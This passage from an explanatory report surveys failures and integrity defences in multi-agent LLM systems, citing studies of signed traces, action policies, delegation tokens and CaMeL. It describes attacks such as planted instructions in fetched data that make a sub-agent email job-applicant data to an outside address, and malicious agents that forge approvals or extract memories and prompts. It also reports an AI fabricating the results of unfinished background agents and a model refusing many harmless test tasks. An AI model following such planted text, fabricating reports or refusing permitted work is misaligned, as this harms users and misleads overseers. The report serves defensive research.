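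Sub-agent use also depends on the instructions developers build into their products. In the version of Codex that *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested, the agent may use sub-agents only if the prompt permits them. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026), a record of changes released on 19 July, describes new instructions for Claude to spawn sub-agents only when the user asks. Claude should also not spawn one just to double-check work that fits in the main conversation, and should avoid redoing work it has delegated. Fewer spawns mean fewer handoffs, but the instructions against double-checking and redoing work may remove checks that would have caught a false report.

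Some users delegate on a much larger scale than SyFI's members. When Anthropic removed Claude Code's limit of 200 spawns per session in August 2026, it said long-running sessions would no longer be blocked from starting new sub-agents. This suggests that some sessions had reached the limit, though Anthropic didn't publish how many.

### Failures in benchmark runs

Session counts don't measure how often delegation goes wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST-Data, the largest labelled collection of multi-agent failures, drawn from 1,642 runs of seven open-source frameworks. Experts studied 150 runs in detail and defined 14 types of failure. OpenAI's o1 language model then labelled the full collection.

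The failure types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faulty checking of the result. Rong He counted at least one misalignment failure in 53.3% of runs. The other two groups were slightly more common, at 58.1% and 55.2%.

The 53.3% is too high an estimate of lost or ignored information because the misalignment group includes failures that can happen to an agent working alone. The group's largest type, with about two-fifths of its labels, is one of these: a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. The table shows the types closest to information loss, followed by the two that concern checking.

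| Type of failure | Share of all failure labels |
|---|---|
| An agent loses recent conversation history | 2.80% |
| A conversation restarts without good reason | 2.20% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.90% |
| An agent withholds information that another needs | 0.85% |
| Nobody checks the result, or the check is incomplete | 8.20% |
| A check reaches the wrong conclusion | 9.10% |

The figures for all 14 types add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of the labels, although Cemri and colleagues present them as the prevalence of each type across the runs.

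In one example of withheld information, an agent that handled a phone service had the correct username format but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. Those failures made the error visible, but a failure of checking can be harder to notice. One framework produced a chess program that compiled without errors but had never been tested against the rules of chess.

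The labels probably miss much of the corrupted information in these runs. None of the 14 types covers false claims that one agent passes to another, because Cemri and colleagues focused on faults that better system design could fix and treated hallucination as a limit of the models. The labelling model also found only 77% of the failures that human experts identified, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs.

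All the runs were attempts at benchmark tasks in programming, mathematics and general assistance, mostly with older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Depending on the framework, 41–87% of attempts failed. Cemri and colleagues also considered closed commercial systems such as Manus, a general-purpose agent, but could not label their failures because they lacked full records of the runs.

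### What developers report

Developers can see more of their own systems than outsiders can, but they choose what to publish. The fullest account is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes a lead agent that sends several sub-agents to search in parallel. Early versions spawned 50 sub-agents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Agents also distracted each other with too many updates.

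Anthropic also observed sub-agents duplicating work, which it attributed to short, vague briefs. After an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both looked into supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the lead agent specify an objective, an output format, suitable tools and sources, and the limits of each task. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic's post gives no failure rates from before and after the change.

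Human testers noticed, where automatic tests had not, that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that produce low-quality pages to attract search traffic, over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Sub-agents that share this preference can't correct one another. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts, which helped. Anthropic's post doesn't trace any particular false statement from a content farm to a final answer, so it is an inference that such statements reached the answers.

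When Anthropic published the post, its lead agent had to wait for each group of sub-agents to finish and could not steer them while they worked. A correction from the user would have reached the sub-agents too late, as it would in the frameworks that copy a parent agent's memory. Anthropic expected that letting agents work without waiting for each other would create new problems, including errors spreading between sub-agents.

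The post also has evidence for delegation. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. This is the same pairing of a strong parent with cheaper readers that did badly with forged records. The gain may come largely from reading more, since token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on a separate web research test. The system also has a citation agent, which goes back to the documents to find passages that support each claim.

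Self-modification helped in one case. Anthropic had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, but a mistake in it would have reached them too.

### Incidents and silent errors

Public lists of incidents mostly contain failures that someone could easily notice. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from agents in production. It covers runaway loops, endless retries and overspending, which all show up on a bill. Neither the catalogue nor the datasets and accounts above count cases of false content passing from one agent to another.

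A few real cases come close to showing corrupted information spreading between agents. Anthropic changed Claude to stop it from fabricating the results of unfinished background agents, which implies that this had happened, but the release note doesn't include how often it happened or what harm it did. The nine gateways that inserted malicious code into models' replies are better documented, but they corrupted information passing from a model to its agent, not between two agents. Most of the other attacks in the preceding sections were demonstrations by researchers.

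Silent corruption is hard to count because it produces no error message. Nearly 5% of tool calls in Rong He's sessions returned an error, but that figure excludes any call that returned a false statement and appeared to succeed. Rong He considered whether the rate of hidden errors could be estimated from how often agents delegate. The model matched the observed delegation rate of 7.8% only when the hidden error rate was below about one in 10,000. Rong He considers that implausibly low and attributes it to the model treating any error as total failure.

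According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code ignores a misspelled field in a sub-agent's definition without warning. A user who misspells the field that assigns a stronger model could therefore get the parent's cheaper model and not notice unless they check which one is running.

Companies also have only a partial view. Anthropic can't reliably group customers' requests to its models into sessions, so it often can't tell which requests belong to the same tree of agents. In its own research system, it monitors how agents make decisions and interact but, for privacy, not the contents of individual conversations. This monitoring can detect that an agent has spawned 50 needless sub-agents, but it would miss a plausible false sentence in a report.

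Finding such a sentence requires both the report and the material the sub-agent read. SyFI's dataset has neither, because the lab removed the text of messages and tool results to protect its users. Two newer collections keep the text. *SWE-chat* (2026) has almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share them, with sub-agents' transcripts where the product records them. It reportedly leans towards successful work, because developers have to save their sessions along with their code. *AgentLogs* (2026) has 635,886 sessions from popular projects on GitHub, including the results of every tool call, though nearly all come from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Researchers could take a random sample of sub-agents' reports from these logs and compare each claim with what the sub-agent had read. That would give an error rate for reports in real use, although it would miss false claims that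 match their sources.

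## Tests of integrity checks across many agents

Comparing every report with its source material would be slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to build cheaper integrity checks. Standard computer security tools help less than one might expect because agents constantly rewrite the information they pass on.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. It can show that nobody has edited an instruction file since a reviewer approved it. But it can't show whether a sub-agent's summary of the payment library's release notes is accurate, because even an accurate summary has a different hash from the notes.

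A filter that scans incoming text for hidden instructions misses messages between agents and ordinary false sentences.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. It shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. If the web reader in the shop example misreads the release notes, it signs its own mistake with a valid signature.

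### A signed record of every hop

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tested signatures in a system with no root agent. Each agent does what it can of a task, adds its result to the work so far, and forwards the rest to another agent of its choice. No agent sees the whole plan, and different organisations may run different agents.

Laws and colleagues used an existing system of this kind, AgentNet, with four agents. The tasks required the agents to combine facts that each held privately. For each of 13 attacks, the researchers ran 20 tasks five times, with one randomly chosen agent acting maliciously. The table shows the results with GPT-6.1-sol. The last column gives the share of attacks in which their defence identified the malicious agent, either alone or as one of two suspects.

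| What the malicious agent does | Effect | Blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a wrong answer | 100% of tasks fail | 100% |
| Tells another agent to return a wrong answer | 86% fail | 99% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 46% fail | 83% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 100% fail | 100% (pair) |
| Alters the record of earlier work | 43% fail | 100% (pair) |
| Always forwards to the least capable agent | 3.7 times the input tokens | 92% |
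| Keeps sending the task out and asking for it back | 3.5 times | 100% |
| Pads the task with extra text | 7.7 times | 100% (pair) |
| Declares itself the coordinator | 5.8 times | 100% (pair) |
| Asks one agent for its memories | 94% leaked | 100% |
| Asks every agent for its memories | 93% leaked | 100% |
| Asks which model an agent runs on | 66% leaked | 100% |
| Asks for an agent's standing prompt | 1% leaked | 100% |

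The effects apply only to runs in which the task reached the malicious agent, which happened 63–74% of the time. An agent that always returned a wrong answer therefore made the system fail about 71% of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. The leakage figures measure how closely the stolen text matched the original. For memories, they cover only the stored past tasks most relevant to the current one.

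Of these attacks, the false intermediate result is the most similar to a false report in a spawning tree. It caused 46% of tasks to fail with GPT-6.1-sol and 86% with the weaker Qwen3.8-27B.

The defence starts with a signed execution trace. At each step *i*, the agent writes a message

mᵢ = (task, time, step, sender, receiver, result, remaining work, …, H(mᵢ₋₁)),

where H(mᵢ₋₁) is the hash of the previous message, and signs it. If an agent later changes an earlier message, its hash no longer matches the one in the message that follows. To hide the change, the attacker would have to forge another agent's signature or find two messages with the same hash, both of which are practically impossible. An agent that signs two different versions of the same step also incriminates itself once someone compares them.

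After the task, an auditor checks the signatures and hashes. A language model then reads the trace and labels one agent as malicious.

### What the auditor leaves out

On average, the defence blamed the right agent in 98% of attacks. For four of the 13 attacks, it could only narrow the blame to two agents, because a broken link doesn't show whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver lied about it. Counting those four as half right lowers the average to 83%. All four changed text that someone else had already signed. An attacker could probably put the same padding or false orders in its own part of a message, where the signature would be valid and only the language model could catch them.

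The study gives no rate of false accusations in clean runs. The auditor is told that exactly one agent is an adversary and that it must name one even if none is obviously malicious, so it would accuse an honest agent in every clean run. Laws and colleagues intend it for cases where a user already suspects a problem. But if a user called the auditor about 100 bad answers, 20 from attacks and 80 from ordinary mistakes, it would identify the attacker about 20 times and accuse an honest agent of malice 80 times.

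The instructions also list the attacker's possible goals. Across seven of the attacks, the auditor found the right agent in 96% of cases with its own prompt and 64% with a more general prompt adapted from research on ordinary failures.

The defence also assumes that malicious agents don't cooperate. Two cooperating agents could confirm each other's false findings, or share their keys so that one could sign as the other. The assumption is hard to justify in a spawning tree, where a compromised parent writes the briefs for all its sub-agents.

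The trace contains what agents told each other but not the material they read, so the auditor can't compare a report with its source. This may be why false intermediate results were the hardest attack to attribute. Auditing a tree of spawned agents would also require a trace that can branch and merge. Laws and colleagues describe one but didn't test it.

The integrity checks themselves add little time. Signing and checking add a negligible delay to runs that normally take about 45 seconds, and the language model's audit takes 3.3 seconds on average.

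### Checking the action instead of the message

Developers can also accept that some agents will be fooled and check what those agents try to do. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain of four agents that worked with 1,000 email records. A supervisor passed the task on, a researcher gathered information, a validator approved or rejected the task, and an executor carried it out. They ran 60 tasks three times each, and 24 of them called for something unsafe.

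Before acting, the executor required a signed token for that task and checked a policy that lists the permitted actions and the records they may affect. In the main attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals and held the real signing key. This program approved every unsafe task. The executor carried out all of them without the two checks and none with both.

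Safin and colleagues then tested each check alone, in one run of the 60 tasks. The policy stopped every unsafe action, but the token stopped none because the attacker could sign valid tokens. Signed tokens may still stop attackers who lack the key, but the study didn't test that case.

The policy's perfect result is less impressive because the first version copied the labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks. They wrote a second version without using the labels, and it matched the labels on all 60 tasks. The experiment shows that a program can enforce a correct policy against a compromised agent, but not that a team could write a correct policy for tasks it hasn't seen.

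In another attack, the researcher read a document that contained a fake approval. The validator never approved an unsafe task, but the fake approval led it to reject 49% of the safe ones. An extra model call that removed claims of prior approval cut this to 7%. The validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy blocked them. The fake approvals were blatant, so subtler ones might get past the extra model call more often.

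This kind of policy doesn't check an agent's reason for acting. The shop's root agent has permission to change the payment code, so the policy would let it make a change based on a false report.

### Tracing authority back to a person

In a tree of agents, enforcing a policy may also require knowing who a sub-agent is acting for. Authenticated delegation gives each agent a credential that records the chain of permission from the user down.

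*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined four widely used systems. It found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen can't trace a sub-agent's authority back to a person by default and don't limit the authority that a parent agent passes on. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools and offers partial support. Its credentials are short-lived and each is tied to one server, but it doesn't record delegation from one agent to another.

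Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product in this field, so they have an interest in finding a gap. They ran only LangGraph, using a scripted agent. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code, and for the protocol they read the specification. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add one.

Their remedy is a broker, a program between the agents and their tools. When a parent agent delegates a task to a sub-agent, the broker issues a token that covers only that task, works only for that sub-agent and soon expires. The broker then checks every tool call against the token and logs the chain of delegation. This resembles the capability registry that Cai and colleagues proposed but didn't test.

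The broker accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it held its parent's full credential. The size of that reduction depends on how narrowly the researchers defined each task. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. The tests did not use a live model or any of the four systems, so they do not show how well a parent agent would choose the right limits for a real task.

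A complete log would show that the shop's owner had authorised the web reader, but nothing about whether the web reader's report was correct.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Data-flow tracking follows information from its source and limits what it can influence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs built on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

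| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The agent picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | An isolated sub-agent reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make that answer wrong |
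| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The agent writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Change the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the agent writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

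Map-reduce is the closest of these to ordinary spawning. In the shop example, the web reader would answer only whether version 5 removes any function that the shop uses. Instructions on a planted page could no longer reach the root agent, but the page could still cause a false "no", which would be enough to break the checkout. A yes-or-no answer also leaves out which function is affected.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. In all six of their designs, they therefore restrict what each agent can do and accept the loss of flexibility.

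### CaMeL between parents and sub-agents

CaMeL, a system from 2025, follows the code-then-execute design. A planning model reads the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a program that lists the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can block a tool call that would, for example, send private data to the wrong person. Planted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new action.

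This guarantee covers a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that it can fail when agents delegate, even if every agent runs CaMeL. They asked a root agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One sub-agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction to email it to an outside address. The root agent's program put the summary into its brief to a second sub-agent. That sub-agent treated the brief as a trusted request from its user, so it sent the email as well as the Slack message.

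Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will lead an agent to put that data into a brief. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of tool calls.

Multi-CaMeL splits each brief into an instruction and a set of named values. The sub-agent's planning model receives the instruction but not the values, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The test used tasks that a root agent shared among two to four sub-agents, with 949 attacked runs per model.

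| Model | Attacks succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks done, no CaMeL | Tasks done, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks done, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
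| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. But CaMeL in each agent stopped all but about nine of the 4,745 attacks, so multi-CaMeL had little left to improve in this test. The attacks also didn't adapt to the defence. The main argument for multi-CaMeL is its guarantee, which doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

Peters-Gill and colleagues say that multi-CaMeL reduces task completion only modestly compared with ordinary CaMeL. The reduction is larger compared with no protection: GPT-5.5 completed 20.6 percentage points fewer tasks, although no attack in this test had worked on the model. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by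 8.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 20.5 points for Fable 5.

Most of the failures occurred because the program has to be written before the agent sees any data. This constraint can also let accidental errors through. In several runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a different machine or period. The parent's program could no longer change, so it continued with the wrong data.

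The guarantee extends to sub-agents at any depth that start fresh and have a single parent, but the tests used a fixed set of sub-agents one level below the root. Multi-CaMeL doesn't yet cover agents that message each other directly, share files or keep a conversation history between calls. The current software can also miss some indirect effects of untrusted data on a value, so it may not fully enforce the guarantee.

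### Labels that spread too far

Some systems track data with labels instead of a fixed program. *SPA* (2026) describes one called FIDES, which labels an agent's whole context for secrecy and trustworthiness. FIDES combines the labels of everything the agent has read and checks each tool call against the combined label. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), SafeFlow passes similar risk labels along a graph of tasks, messages and agents.

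Labels tend to spread until they block useful work, a problem known as label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures it in a simulation without language models. Tasks had 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data, and an agent that received such data kept the sensitive label from then on. The paper uses the share of tool calls that ended up with the label as a stand-in for blocked work.

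With five working agents and four sensitive calls, a hierarchy labelled about four percentage points more of the calls than direct links would have. The extra labels came from managers that picked up labels from the data they passed between branches. Using more agents reduced the spread of labels, because each agent handled less of the data. But if every agent can contact every other, five agents have ten links to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Even the best layout didn't prevent label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

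The shop's upgrade shows why, because the root agent has to change code based on a public web page, which a strict rule against untrusted influence forbids. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents may have good reason to follow outside documentation and suggests human approval for such cases.

Tracking is also harder when a model rewrites information in its own words. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) try to track meaning and influence instead of exact text, including through memory. In 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks, their program was better than FIDES at detecting when untrusted data flowed into risky actions. It analyses runs after they finish, so it can help explain an incident but not prevent it.

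### Finding the step that went wrong

If an error gets past these checks, developers have to find where it began before they can withdraw or roll back everything that depends on it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) turned this search into a standard test called Who&When. A program reads the log of a failed run and has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

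*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compares eight methods on 1,228 failed runs. The paper's own method first estimates which earlier messages each step relied on. For each of the most likely messages, it then uses a model to determine whether the agent used the message faithfully, introduced a new error or passed on an old one. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Tracing dependencies would show that the two steps were connected, but finding the mistake requires comparing their contents.

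BLADE identified the right agent in 66.8% of cases and the right step in 57.6%, averaged over five sets of runs. The same model scored 60.3% and 52.0% when given the whole log at once. All 1,228 analyses cost about $1.90 in total.

Results varied widely around the averages. BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of runs from Magentic-One with planted errors, but in only 31.0% and 54.0% of runs in the two sets with natural failures. In the harder of these two sets, it did no better than a simple method that repeatedly halves the log. In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy fell from 78.8% for runs with four to seven agent steps to 56.1% for longer ones, so finding the error in a deep spawning tree would probably be harder still.

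When researchers plant an error, they know which step is wrong. According to *ReCast* (2026), the newer test Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by adding an error to a successful run. But Guo and colleagues found that clues in the logs revealed the planted step in 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs they used, so they removed the clues before using the runs. Leaving them in could make measured accuracy far too high.

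Some of the apparent errors may arise because the test accepts only one cause for each failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several reasonable explanations and that models do better when a test allows for this. The shop's checkout might break because the web reader misread the page and the agent above it failed to check the report. Correcting either error would have prevented the failure.

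These results look much worse than the 98% from the signed traces, but the tasks differ. Laws and colleagues' auditor had to identify one deliberate attacker among four agents, usually in a short run, and did not have to find the step.

### The checks side by side

The table also includes source quotation, which reduced errors in the experiments with forged records.

| Check | What it detects | When it acts | Cost | What it misses |
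|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Any change to a file | When an agent loads the file | Very low | Content that was false from the start, and bad summaries |
| Entrance filter | Text that resembles an attack | Before an agent reads it | Some false alarms | Messages between agents, and plain falsehoods |
| Signed trace | Forged or altered messages | At each hop | Negligible delay | False reports with valid signatures |
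| Auditor of the trace | The agent behind an attack | After the task | 3.3 seconds per task | Cooperating attackers; it also accuses someone in every clean run |
| Policy on actions | Forbidden actions | Before each action | Someone has to write the policy | Permitted actions based on false information |
| Delegation tokens | Actions beyond the delegated task | At each tool call | Microseconds, plus the work of running a broker | Misuse within the task |
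| Multi-CaMeL | Planted text that would change the plan | During the task | 8–21 percentage points fewer completed tasks with the two strongest models | False values, direct messages and shared files |
| Trust and secrecy labels | Untrusted or secret data on its way to a restricted tool | At each tool call | Blocks some legitimate work | False content from trusted sources |
| Failure attribution | The agent and step behind a failure | After a known failure | About 0.15 cents per run | About 42% of decisive steps, and failures that nobody notices |
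| Source quotation | Claims that the source doesn't support | Before the parent uses the report | Extra reading | Forged or mistaken sources |

If the shop's web reader misread genuine release notes, source quotation would be the only check likely to expose the mistake before the root agent changed the code. If the release notes were wrong, the quotation would be accurate and the check would miss the error. The shop could still catch it by running a test payment on version 5 before the upgrade goes live.
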